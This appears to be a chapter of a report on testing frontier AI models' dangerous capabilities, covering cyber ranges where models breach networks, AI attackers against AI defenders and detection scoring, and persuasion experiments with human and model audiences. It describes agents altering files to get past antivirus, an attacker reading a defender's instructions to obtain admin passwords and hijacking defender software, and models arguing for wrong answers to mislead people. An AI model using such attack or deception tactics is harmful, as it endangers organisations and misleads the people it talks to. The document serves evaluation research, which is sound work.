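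### Which way each limitation pushes the result

Whether a test result is too high or too low depends on the question it is used to answer. For Zero Energy, a useful question is how often the same model, directed by a capable attacker, would reach the same goal at a real company that had taken similar care over its security. If a rate of 100% is wrong as an answer to that question, it can only be too high, and most of the limitations that the institute lists could make it so.

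*Disabled safeguards* make the result overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the model, though not what an attacker could do after stealing it or getting around its protections. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Every run had the safeguards off, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

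*The missing security team* also makes the result too high for any company that has one. This matters more than usual because the models worked by trial and error. A failed attempt on an unwatched network wastes only time and tokens, but on a watched one it may lead to the attacker losing access. At the median of 15.4 hours, defenders would have about two working shifts to notice something, though measuring how often they would requires a test that includes defenders.

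*The disabled Windows protection* is a set of features called virtualization-based security, which keep sensitive data such as login secrets in an isolated part of the computer. The institute turned it off because it worked badly on a range made of virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. If the models' route depended on something this protection guards, turning it off could have made the range much easier to attack. Otherwise, it made no difference.

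*The older patches* date from before September 2026, at least two months before the test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The result is therefore too high for a company that patches every week, especially in a year when software makers have issued patches at record rates. But many companies lag by more than two months, and the range may have been better patched than their systems. The models also had no internet access, so they would have had to rediscover any flaws made public since their training.

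The router error gave the models direct access to protected internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into outward-facing computers. The institute treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold. The result is therefore too high as a measure of breaking in from outside, but roughly right as a measure of what the models can do once inside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures are more informative, because it failed even with help.

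*The small network*, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten machines, could push the result either way.

Other conditions worked against the models. The institute gave them no internet access, which a real attacker would have. According to the technical report, better tools around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the results. None of these could raise a score of 12 out of 12, but they could make the attack cheaper and faster. GPT-5.6 Sol had room to improve, so its score may be too low. The institute accepts that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have let it succeed.

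The goal was also limited to taking control of the research computers, which is a step towards theft or sabotage. The runs ended there, so they don't show whether a model could keep its access, escape notice or do damage. They also don't measure uplift, because no human attackers took part, with or without the model's help.

The institute asks readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' ability, because a model that has broken into this network can do at least this much and possibly a good deal more. But 100% is not a floor for success against real companies, where the rate could be lower because the test left out some defences and gave the models a head start.

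Testers can measure several of these effects. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in computing at the median price. Fixing the router and updating the patches should be cheap compared with building the range, so it makes sense to test those changes first, one at a time. Testing the Windows protection would probably require a different arrangement of machines, and testing against a security team would require people. The institute already plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Even if success stays at 12 out of 12 after a change, a rise in the median time from 15 hours to 60 would show that the change had made the opponent stronger.

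### What makes a range realistic

A planted route guarantees that a range is solvable and lets the builders count steps and give partial credit. But the route contains only weaknesses the builders thought of. If those resemble well-known teaching examples, a model may recognise them from its training and score higher than its hacking skill warrants.

Without a planted route, testers can't count the steps a model completed, so a model that nearly succeeded can look the same as one that got nowhere. They can recover some of that information by setting milestones that don't assume a particular route. In a network like Zero Energy's, they could record whether the model gained any login and which of the three parts of the network it reached.

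A range with no planted weaknesses may still have unrealistic ones. Experts spent five months designing and reviewing Zero Energy, so any remaining weaknesses were the kind that careful people miss. An ordinary company also has weaknesses from mergers, staff who left without handing over their work, and temporary fixes that became permanent. In this respect, the router error was one of the range's more realistic features, because it was unintentional, the reviewers missed it, and real networks contain misconfigurations too. It is still a limitation because the institute meant to test one starting position and ended up testing another.

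Testers can also find natural weaknesses without building a network by using real products as targets. Irregular did this with GPT-6 Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. This kind of test measures how well a model attacks current software, but not whether it can cross a company's network.

The effect of a network's size depends on where its weaknesses come from. Suppose a model wins if it finds one flawed computer, and it has 20 hours and needs half an hour to check each computer, so it can check 40. In one design, the builders plant a flaw in exactly one computer. In the other, each computer has a 1% chance of a natural flaw, whatever the size of the network.

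| | 20 computers | 500 computers |
|---|---|---|
| One planted flaw | 100% | 8% |
| Natural flaws, 1% chance each | 18% | 33% |

Making the network bigger makes the planted flaw much harder to find, because the model runs out of time. It makes natural flaws easier to find, because the small network usually contains none. With unlimited time, finding a natural flaw in the large network is easier still, because there is a 99% chance that it contains at least one. Enlarging a range like The Last Ones without adding weaknesses therefore makes it more secure, whereas a larger Zero Energy built to the same standard might well be less secure. Real networks are more complicated, because a flaw in the canteen's booking system helps an attacker only if it gives access to other systems that matter. Good separation between the parts of a network therefore removes some of the advantage that size gives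 the attacker.

Clutter raises the chance that any one computer has a flaw. A forgotten server gets no patches and may still hold an administrator's password from years ago. But clutter also wastes an attacker's effort, because old diagrams describe networks that no longer exist and promising accounts turn out to be closed. An AI model has to use tokens reading all this and may base its plan on an outdated document. A model that does well on clean ranges could therefore do worse in a real company, even though the company has more flaws. Running the same model on the same range with and without the clutter would test this.

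Real users are the hardest part of a target to imitate. They reuse passwords, leave files in shared folders and stay logged in over lunch, all of which helps an attacker. Scripts can copy some of these habits, but they are much worse at imitating an employee who believes a convincing phone call, or one who rings the help desk because the computer is behaving oddly. A range without users therefore leaves out some easy ways to break in and some ways an attacker might be caught by accident. The balance will differ between a hospital with thousands of staff and a research firm with 30.

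Cloud services are hard to test because testers can't copy a large provider's login system into their own laboratory. Attacking the live system would need the provider's permission and could affect its other customers. The provider may patch faster than the customer would, which makes the target stronger, but its login page is also open to the whole internet. Until testers reach an arrangement with providers, results from ranges like Zero Energy will apply most directly to organisations that still run their systems on their own machines.

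## Hacking tests: adding defenders who watch and respond

Zero Energy had no security team to notice what the models were doing. An *active defender* is a person or program that watches for an attack while it happens and responds, for instance by closing an account or disconnecting a computer. With an active defender, each action that leaves a trace adds to the risk that the attack will be stopped. Suppose each such action has a 3% chance of drawing a response that ends the attack. An attacker who needs 10 of these actions completes them all 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), while one who needs 50 does so only 22% of the time.

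Detecting an attack does not stop it unless the defender responds in the right way. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated defender against an attacker who kept returning with a stolen password. A version that followed fixed rules ended the attacker's session each time but never went beyond that. A version that added a language model to the rules kept track of the earlier failures and restricted the use of the password.

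### The same attacker with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without a defender. The defender was either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

Two of their networks, with 6 and 30 computers, came from MHBench, an open-source platform. Each computer held a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and each session lasted 60 minutes. The testers tried three ways of placing the defender: on one computer along a likely attack route, on every computer separately, or centrally, with full control of all the computers. The other two networks came from CYBER RANGES, a firm that builds exercises for military and government clients. One imitates a technology company and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. For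 these two networks, the testers counted the computers the attacker fully controlled and set no fixed time limit.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 computers, all defended | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers, one defended | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21, depending on which one | 18 to 20 |
| 30 computers, all defended | 20 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
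| Technology company | 11 of 13 computers (best of two sessions) | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | All, after about 48 hours in total | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Guarding a single computer made little difference, because the attacker went in through an identical server next to it. Defending every computer reduced captured flags to zero, whether each computer had its own defender or one defender controlled them all. With a single defender, Opus 4.6 protected all 30 computers for $1.31, compared with $63 for 30 separate defenders.

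At the technology company, the Opus defender lost, though it slowed the attacker from about 4 hours to 12. It changed passwords across the network but left the default logins on the monitoring system, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's logs. alias2-mini changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

The paper's introduction reports that the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to 0% on both MHBench networks, but only the smaller network started at 100%. On the larger one, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags (67%) with no defender. The paper also credits defenders with flags that the attacker didn't reach even when undefended. A defender on the larger network that left the attacker with the same 20 flags therefore gets a success rate of 33%.

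### How much of the effect came from the defender

The zeros on MHBench overstate the defenders' skill. On the 30-computer network, the defenders set the firewalls to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. They set similar rules on the smaller network. They had instructions to keep services running, but the testers did not score this. Cutting off a network within minutes does stop attackers, but a short script could do the same, and few companies could stay in business with their servers unreachable.

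Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one run for each combination of network, placement and defender model, and they acknowledge that varying defences require statistics rather than single runs. On MHBench, the attacker captured no flags in the eight runs with every computer defended. If its chance of capturing a flag was the same in each run, that chance could still be as high as about 31% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

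The result at the technology company is less reliable. The claimed 45% reduction is the drop from 11 computers to 6, but the attacker also took over only 6 of 13 in the other undefended session, after some workstations crashed. The slowdown to 12 hours is better evidence that the defender helped, although it too comes from a single run.

In the tests on the healthcare provider and the agency, the undefended runs lasted much longer than the defended ones. Without defenders, the attacker needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take everything, whereas the testers stopped the defended runs after roughly 7 and 5 hours. It is fairer to compare the defended runs, in which the attacker took no computers, with the first undefended session, in which it took three in about 4 hours. The gap is then much smaller than when the defended runs are compared with the full 48 hours.

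When alias2-mini was the defender, the attacker failed mainly because of strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place. The small model put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the internal network, while the attack was aimed at the outward-facing servers, and it never noticed the attacker. The Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker might have failed in that run anyway, since it also failed when the defender didn't notice it.

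Both defenders had large advantages on the CYBER RANGES networks. They received a full map, administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start. The paper calls this realistic because defenders know their own network and attackers have to discover it. This justifies the map, but few security teams are allowed to change every password and firewall rule in half an hour without asking anyone. The head start also makes it hard to tell how much of the protection came from securing the network beforehand and how much from responding during the attack. A third condition could separate the two by giving the defender 30 minutes to secure the network and switching it off before the attack begins. If the attacker did as badly there as against an active defender, watching and responding added no protection.

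The attacker was poorly prepared for a live defender. Its general instructions were to be stealthy and patient, but the sample messages that started its sessions did not mention a defender, and the testers had picked its team set-up on undefended networks. In practice it was noisy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. The 60-minute limit on MHBench also makes the defender look stronger, because the attacker has too little time to move slowly and the defender only has to hold out for an hour.

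Testers also have to isolate the attacker from the defender. In one early run the two shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. The testers then moved the attacker and defender to separate machines.

Several of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, but the paper declares no competing interests. It presents alias2-mini as evidence that small models can be competent defenders. That is a generous reading, because one defence missed the attacker and another ended in a lockout. The paper reports both failures in detail, but a replication by researchers with no financial interest in the products would be useful.

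### Whether a test with an AI defender stays difficult

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues predict that such ranges will stay difficult because both sides improve together. Their experiment does not establish this, since every defended run used the same attacking model. In those runs, the weaker defender matched the stronger one on three of the four networks.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, has clearer results. It reports 20 six-hour attacks, all against an AI defender. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, this time imitating five known hacking groups. It won all 10 runs on an enterprise network, but all 10 on a military network ended with the defender holding out or in a stalemate. Which of the two models defended made no difference to these outcomes.

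The result therefore depended on the network. If replacing a small defender model with a frontier model does not change who wins, there is little reason yet to expect next year's better defenders to offset improvements in attackers. By this measure, one network is already at the ceiling and the other at the floor, which is the problem that defenders were supposed to solve. Defenders also bring tools that attackers can use. In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing computers and used it to control them.

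If the prediction is right, a steady success rate will hide changes on both sides, as these invented figures show.

| | 2026 defender | 2027 defender |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 attacker | 40% | 15% |
| 2027 attacker | 75% | 40% |

When each year's attacker faces the same year's defender, it succeeds 40% of the time in both years. Only tests across years show that both sides have improved. The new attacker succeeds almost twice as often against last year's defences, and the new defender cuts the old attacker's success rate by more than half.

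To run these tests, testers have to keep the old defender. This is easier with a model that runs on their own machines, because they can store it with its instructions and tools. Small models like alias2-mini are therefore useful in testing even where better defenders are available, because keeping the defender the same matters more for tracking attackers than having a strong one.

Scores for defenders depend just as much on the attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark for automated network defence, in which scores nearer zero are better. One defender scored −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against a different one. Three published rankings of defenders use only the standard attacker, and all three omit this from the table that readers would consult.

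In contests between models, both sides can change from one test to the next. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* includes 20-minute matches in which a model called alias1 plays against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with each side both attacking and defending. If alias1 wins more often next year, it may have improved, or it may have faced weaker opponents.

### How defenders behaved in other tests

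In attack-and-defence contests, each team protects a vulnerable computer while attacking the other team's identical one. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing every role. Attackers got into the other team's computer in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3%), and defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 (54.3%).

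The defenders' lead disappears under stricter definitions of success. They patched a flaw and kept their services fully available in only 11 cases (23.9%). They did both and also kept the attacker out in only 7 (15.2%), and that includes matches where the attacker failed to find a way in. Defenders often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. In one match, both teams patched something but scored 0 and 50 out of 200 for availability. People sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents.

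These defenders behaved like hurried system administrators, so their results are only weak evidence of how well they could watch for an intruder. But the contest did score uptime, which the MHBench tests left out. Under its stricter definitions, a defender that made every server unreachable would have failed. Hack The Box, which owned the platform, closed it in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there with newer models.

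In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks with 156 computers in total. Some networks contain antivirus software, decoy services to attract intruders, or a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Of the six AI systems they tested, GPT-5.5 was best at spreading through these networks from an entry point, with an average success rate of 31.7%. The others averaged between about 6% and 15%.

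The agents were better at getting around blocks than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, some agents changed the file and soon regained access. But the agents repeatedly set off the decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth is still a challenge for current agents.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the agents had no reason to be stealthy. The score counted compromised computers and did not deduct points for alerts. The agents' instructions were to work aggressively and keep moving, because reaching many computers usually beats going deep into one. An agent that ignored the decoys' purpose was therefore still following its instructions. Liu and colleagues also did not run the same networks with the defences switched off, so it is unknown how much the defences hindered the agents.

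Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and ten professionals on a live, staffed university network of about 8,000 computers. The best version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals.

The network was real and its owners kept it patched, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. It may have affected the ranking. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so it could follow several leads while a person followed one. That much simultaneous activity might have been a handicap if staff had been free to respond.

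A study like this could also measure stealth with almost no extra work. If the staff log the time of every action they would have blocked, the testers can work out afterwards what each participant had found by then. The result would be only an estimate, since a blocked attacker might try something else, but logging would not endanger the network or interrupt the test.

None of these studies put an AI attacker against a human security team that was trying to stop it, which would be expensive and hard to repeat. Simulations are much easier to repeat. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) measures each attacker's performance over 200 runs against a simulated automated defender, which is enough to detect fairly small differences between attackers. But the defender follows a fixed rule, restoring any computer on which it finds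 a malicious file. The results are precise, but they measure performance against a defender that no company has. A sensible compromise is to use simulations to choose a few conditions, then test each one ten or more times on a live range, where time is limited.

### Scoring detection and response

Once a defender is present, a single success rate hides too much. Testers can record four things in every run:

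- *Success*: whether the attacker reached the goal within the time limit.
- *Success before detection*: whether it reached the goal before the defender first recognised the attack. The rate is a share of all runs, including those in which the attacker failed.
- *Time to detection*: how long after the attacker's first action the defender recognised the attack.
- *Damage before containment*: what the attacker had taken or broken by the time the defender shut it out, or by the end of the run if the defender never did.

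In an invented example, two AI attackers each make ten attempts to reach a customer database on the same watched network, with a limit of eight hours. One works fast and the other slowly.

| | Fast attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Success before detection | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Median time to detection | 25 minutes | 6 hours |
| Average number of computers lost before containment | 12 | 5 |

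The fast attacker is more dangerous if we count all successes, but the slow one is more dangerous if we count only successes before detection. The fast attacker usually sets off an alarm within half an hour, but the defender needs time to shut it out, and in six runs the attacker reaches the database first. It also does more damage along the way.

The ranking that matters depends on the harm. A spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year needs to stay unnoticed, so success before detection is the better measure. An extortionist who encrypts a hospital's files will announce the attack anyway, so the better measure is how many computers the hospital loses before someone intervenes. A tester worried about both harms should report both measures, because an average of the two would not describe either harm well.

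Defenders' rankings can also change with the measure used, because early detection helps only if the defender then responds effectively. At the technology company in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the small model alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours. Yet alias2-mini lost 11 computers and the Opus defender lost 6.

Time to detection is also easy to miscalculate. In the invented example, the defender did not notice the slow attacker in four of the ten runs. Leaving those runs out would make the attacker look easier to catch than it was. The testers should record them as "more than eight hours". They can still calculate a median as long as the defender notices the attack in more than half of the runs. They also need to decide in advance what counts as detection. An unread warning in a log should not count, because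 no one can respond to it.

Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second computer, with 27 seconds as the fastest case. Opus needed 32 minutes to notice the intruder in its best run, so on average it would do so just after that move.

Boboila and colleagues propose comparing defenders with a score that covers the whole attack, not just its end. It combines how far the attacker has spread, the harm to essential systems and the disruption the defender causes. If two defenders both finish with a clean network, one after ten minutes of damage and the other after seven hours, their combined scores will differ, even though a measurement at the end would show no difference. The score depends on how much weight the testers give each part, so they should publish the parts as well.

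Testers also have to measure the disruption a defender causes when there is no attack. A defender that raises the alarm at everything will detect every attacker immediately, and most cyber ranges have no employees to report the disruption. Testers can run the same defender for a few days on a network with simulated staff and no intruder, and count the false alarms and the hours of lost service.

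## Persuasion tests: choosing the audience

Most persuasion tests recruit their *audience*, the people a system tries to persuade, from online panels of paid survey-takers. The opponent in such a test is an adult who has agreed to listen, has set aside ten minutes and has little to lose by changing their mind. Testers can change the opponent by recruiting people who disagree, warning participants, paying them to be right or letting them leave.

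### Turning a conversation into a score

In a typical test, participants rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for it, and rate it again. A comparison group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* to test 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants, and found an average effect of 9.4 points.

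The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group does. In those experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was about 10 points more persuasive than no argument, but only 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word argument written by the same model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their comparison group one-sided information cards. Their tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro therefore compare a chat with a biased text, and the effects would probably have been larger if the comparison group had seen no argument.

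Opinions also drift back after persuasion, and only about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained one month later. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months after each had talked to an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

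Giving a rating takes almost no effort, so some tests also record what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

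The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Filling the chat with facts about the issue was among the best of eight methods for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures (+16.2 points, against +23.7 for a mixture of all the methods). Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two kinds of effect was only 0.05, but with so few versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result for facts is therefore better evidence that a method's effect on opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

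An exploratory analysis suggests that opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A tester who recruits only opponents could therefore miss much of a model's ability to mobilise people, and one who recruits only supporters could miss much of its ability to change minds.

Donations are another measure of behaviour. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People may be more willing to give away a bonus they have just received than their own savings, so these participants were probably weaker opponents than the targets of a real fraud.

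### Starting opinion and knowledge

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 9.4 overall. That 5.8-point gap is larger than both the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o and the 1.6 points the researchers expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power. A developer that tested an old model on the general public and a new one only on people who disagreed could mistake the change of audience for a large gain in ability.

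Part of the gap arises because opponents have more room to move up. Someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points, while someone at 90 can rise by only 10. A larger effect on opponents therefore doesn't show that they are more gullible. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing issues with middling support and by reporting the effect separately for each range of starting opinions.

People's starting opinions also affect how persuaders compare. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems led the humans by 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th). The lead varied less with knowledge of the issue, from 7.0 points among the less informed to 5.4 among the better informed.

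### A warning about political bias

People also resist a speaker they distrust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

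Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- *No warning*: a blank waiting screen.
- *General warning*: AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, so people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- *Partisan warning*: ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party's side, and its answers may too.
- *Strong partisan warning*: the same text, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

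Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

| Screen | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost, compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9–35%) |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The strong warning also cut the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made no detectable difference. This suggests that telling people the AI favours the other side can make them wary, but a standard notice that AI can be biased probably won't. The strong warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with more and less trust in AI.

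DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model read pairs of chat transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot. A test in which participants only read a message may therefore underestimate how well a wary audience resists persuasion, although the transcripts don't establish that arguing protected people.

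Because participants were assigned to the screens at random, the 0.34-point difference between no warning and the strong one is good evidence that the warning worked. The 28% figure is less certain because there was no comparison group that skipped the conversation. People picked for holding a belief tend to express it a little less firmly when asked again, so agreement might have fallen without any persuasion. If 0.20 points of the fall had nothing to do with ChatGPT, the strong warning removed 0.34 of a 1.00-point effect, or 34% instead of 28%, which still leaves most of ChatGPT's influence in place.

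### Money for being right

People who lose money when someone misleads them have a reason to be careful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader, who could also earn money, or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and for the wrong one on others.

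Participants who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Good advice could add at most 29.8 points, while deception could take away as many as 70.2, so Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. By this measure, the audience resisted deception better than good advice.

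The experiment can't show how much the money protected people, because every quiz taker could earn it. Measuring that would require a second group that got the same questions and persuader but was paid a flat fee.

The audience also became warier during the quiz. On the first question, participants followed Claude's suggestions more often than a human's by about 13 percentage points, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. It averaged 7.6 points over the whole quiz, so a one-question test would have made Claude's advantage look nearly twice as large. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no similar drop. Testers should therefore report how many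 times the system has already tried to persuade the same person, and how often it was wrong.

### Freedom to leave and paid attention

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests they found the conversation interesting. However, they had signed up for a study, and the researchers doubt that many other people would voluntarily sustain long, demanding political discussions with an AI system.

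The audience's attention may matter especially for AI persuaders because they write so much. In the contest with human experts, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. An audience that reads only the first few lines of each reply on a phone might reduce the AI's advantage in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

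Finding people who will listen also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes this expense in its simulations and estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It still concludes that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies at the time, because campaigns would struggle to get enough voters to talk to the chatbots. It predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them.

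### One chatbot, two audiences

The invented test of a chatbot that argues for a road charge can show how these choices combine. Suppose the testers recruit a naive audience, which knows nothing about the chatbot, and a wary one, which first reads a leaflet that argues against the charge and warns that the company that will collect the charge built the chatbot. In each audience, half the participants talk with the chatbot about the charge and half talk with it about gardening.

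| | Naive audience | Wary audience |
|---|---|---|
| Average support at the start, before any leaflet | 45 | 45 |
| After a chat about the charge | 56 | 46 |
| After a chat about gardening | 46 | 40 |
| Effect of the chatbot | 10 | 6 |
| Share who would leave at once if they could | 10% | 33% |
| Effect when participants are free to leave | 9 | 4 |

In the wary audience, the leaflet lowered support by 6 points, from 46 to 40, among people who discussed gardening, and the chatbot's argument offset the whole drop. Without the gardening groups, the testers would see only that support rose by 11 points in the naive audience and by 1 point in the wary one, and they might conclude that the chatbot hardly works on wary people. The comparison group therefore has to receive the same warning as the group that hears the argument.

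The last row counts everyone who began the test. It assumes that the chatbot doesn't affect people who leave and that those who stay respond like the average participant. Testers who excluded people who left would still report 6 points for the wary audience instead of 4.

A test on a captive, naive audience gives an effect of 10 points. The average falls to 6.5 when everyone is free to leave and half the audience is wary, and to 5.25 when three quarters are wary. The chatbot is the same in every case. Deciding which mix resembles the public is a separate task.

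Telling these effects apart takes a large sample, even for a single warning. If final ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the testers need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between effects of 10 and 6 points.

### Other topics, countries and studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested how far results carry over from one setting to another, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read the one-sided cards. The chat had the clearest advantage over the cards for investments and the smallest for food supplements.

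The health result may be a poor measure of how well people resist persuasion on health. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic, possibly because of its safety training. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive, so the model would look weaker in comparison.

Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were more likely to commit money or agree to take a further step, but less likely to become firmer in their existing views. These comparisons measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the chatbot added to the cards. People in one country may donate more readily, whoever asks. The results are therefore a good reason not to apply British donation rates to India, but they are weaker evidence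 that AI is more or less persuasive there.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. Telling the model to use such tactics raised the share of its replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or actions on those policies. Testers therefore can't estimate a model's influence by counting tactics in its transcripts.

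Results vary widely between studies too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically nothing. But about 76% of the variation between the results came from something other than chance, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. This variation is in the gap between models and humans, not in how far either moved an audience.

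Model version, conversation format and topic together appeared to explain 82% of the real differences between studies. With only 12 results and five terms in the equation, much of that fit could be luck, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge. All seven studies recruited from online panels, mostly in the United States, so the analysis can't show how a different audience would have responded. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is a poor guide to current models. In the 2026 contest, newer models beat even elite debaters by 4.6 points.

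### Models as stand-in audiences

A model used as the audience costs less than a human participant, doesn't get tired, and isn't harmed by being manipulated. OpenAI used models as audiences in two of its earlier tests. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tried to talk another model into handing over money. In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a secret word. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses o4-mini as the voter in every conversation to keep the voter's initial opinion constant. Nearly all the models in that test won the voter over more than half the time.

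Using the same audience in every test makes persuaders easier to compare, but the success rate depends on which model plays the audience. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models with up to four rounds of misleading arguments written by GPT-4o. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini resisted 72% of the time and the small model Llama 3.2-3B only 3.5%. The same persuader would therefore seem fairly weak if tested on GPT-4o-mini and almost irresistible if tested on Llama 3.2-3B. Larger models did not always resist more often. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted 49% of the time, compared with 33% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

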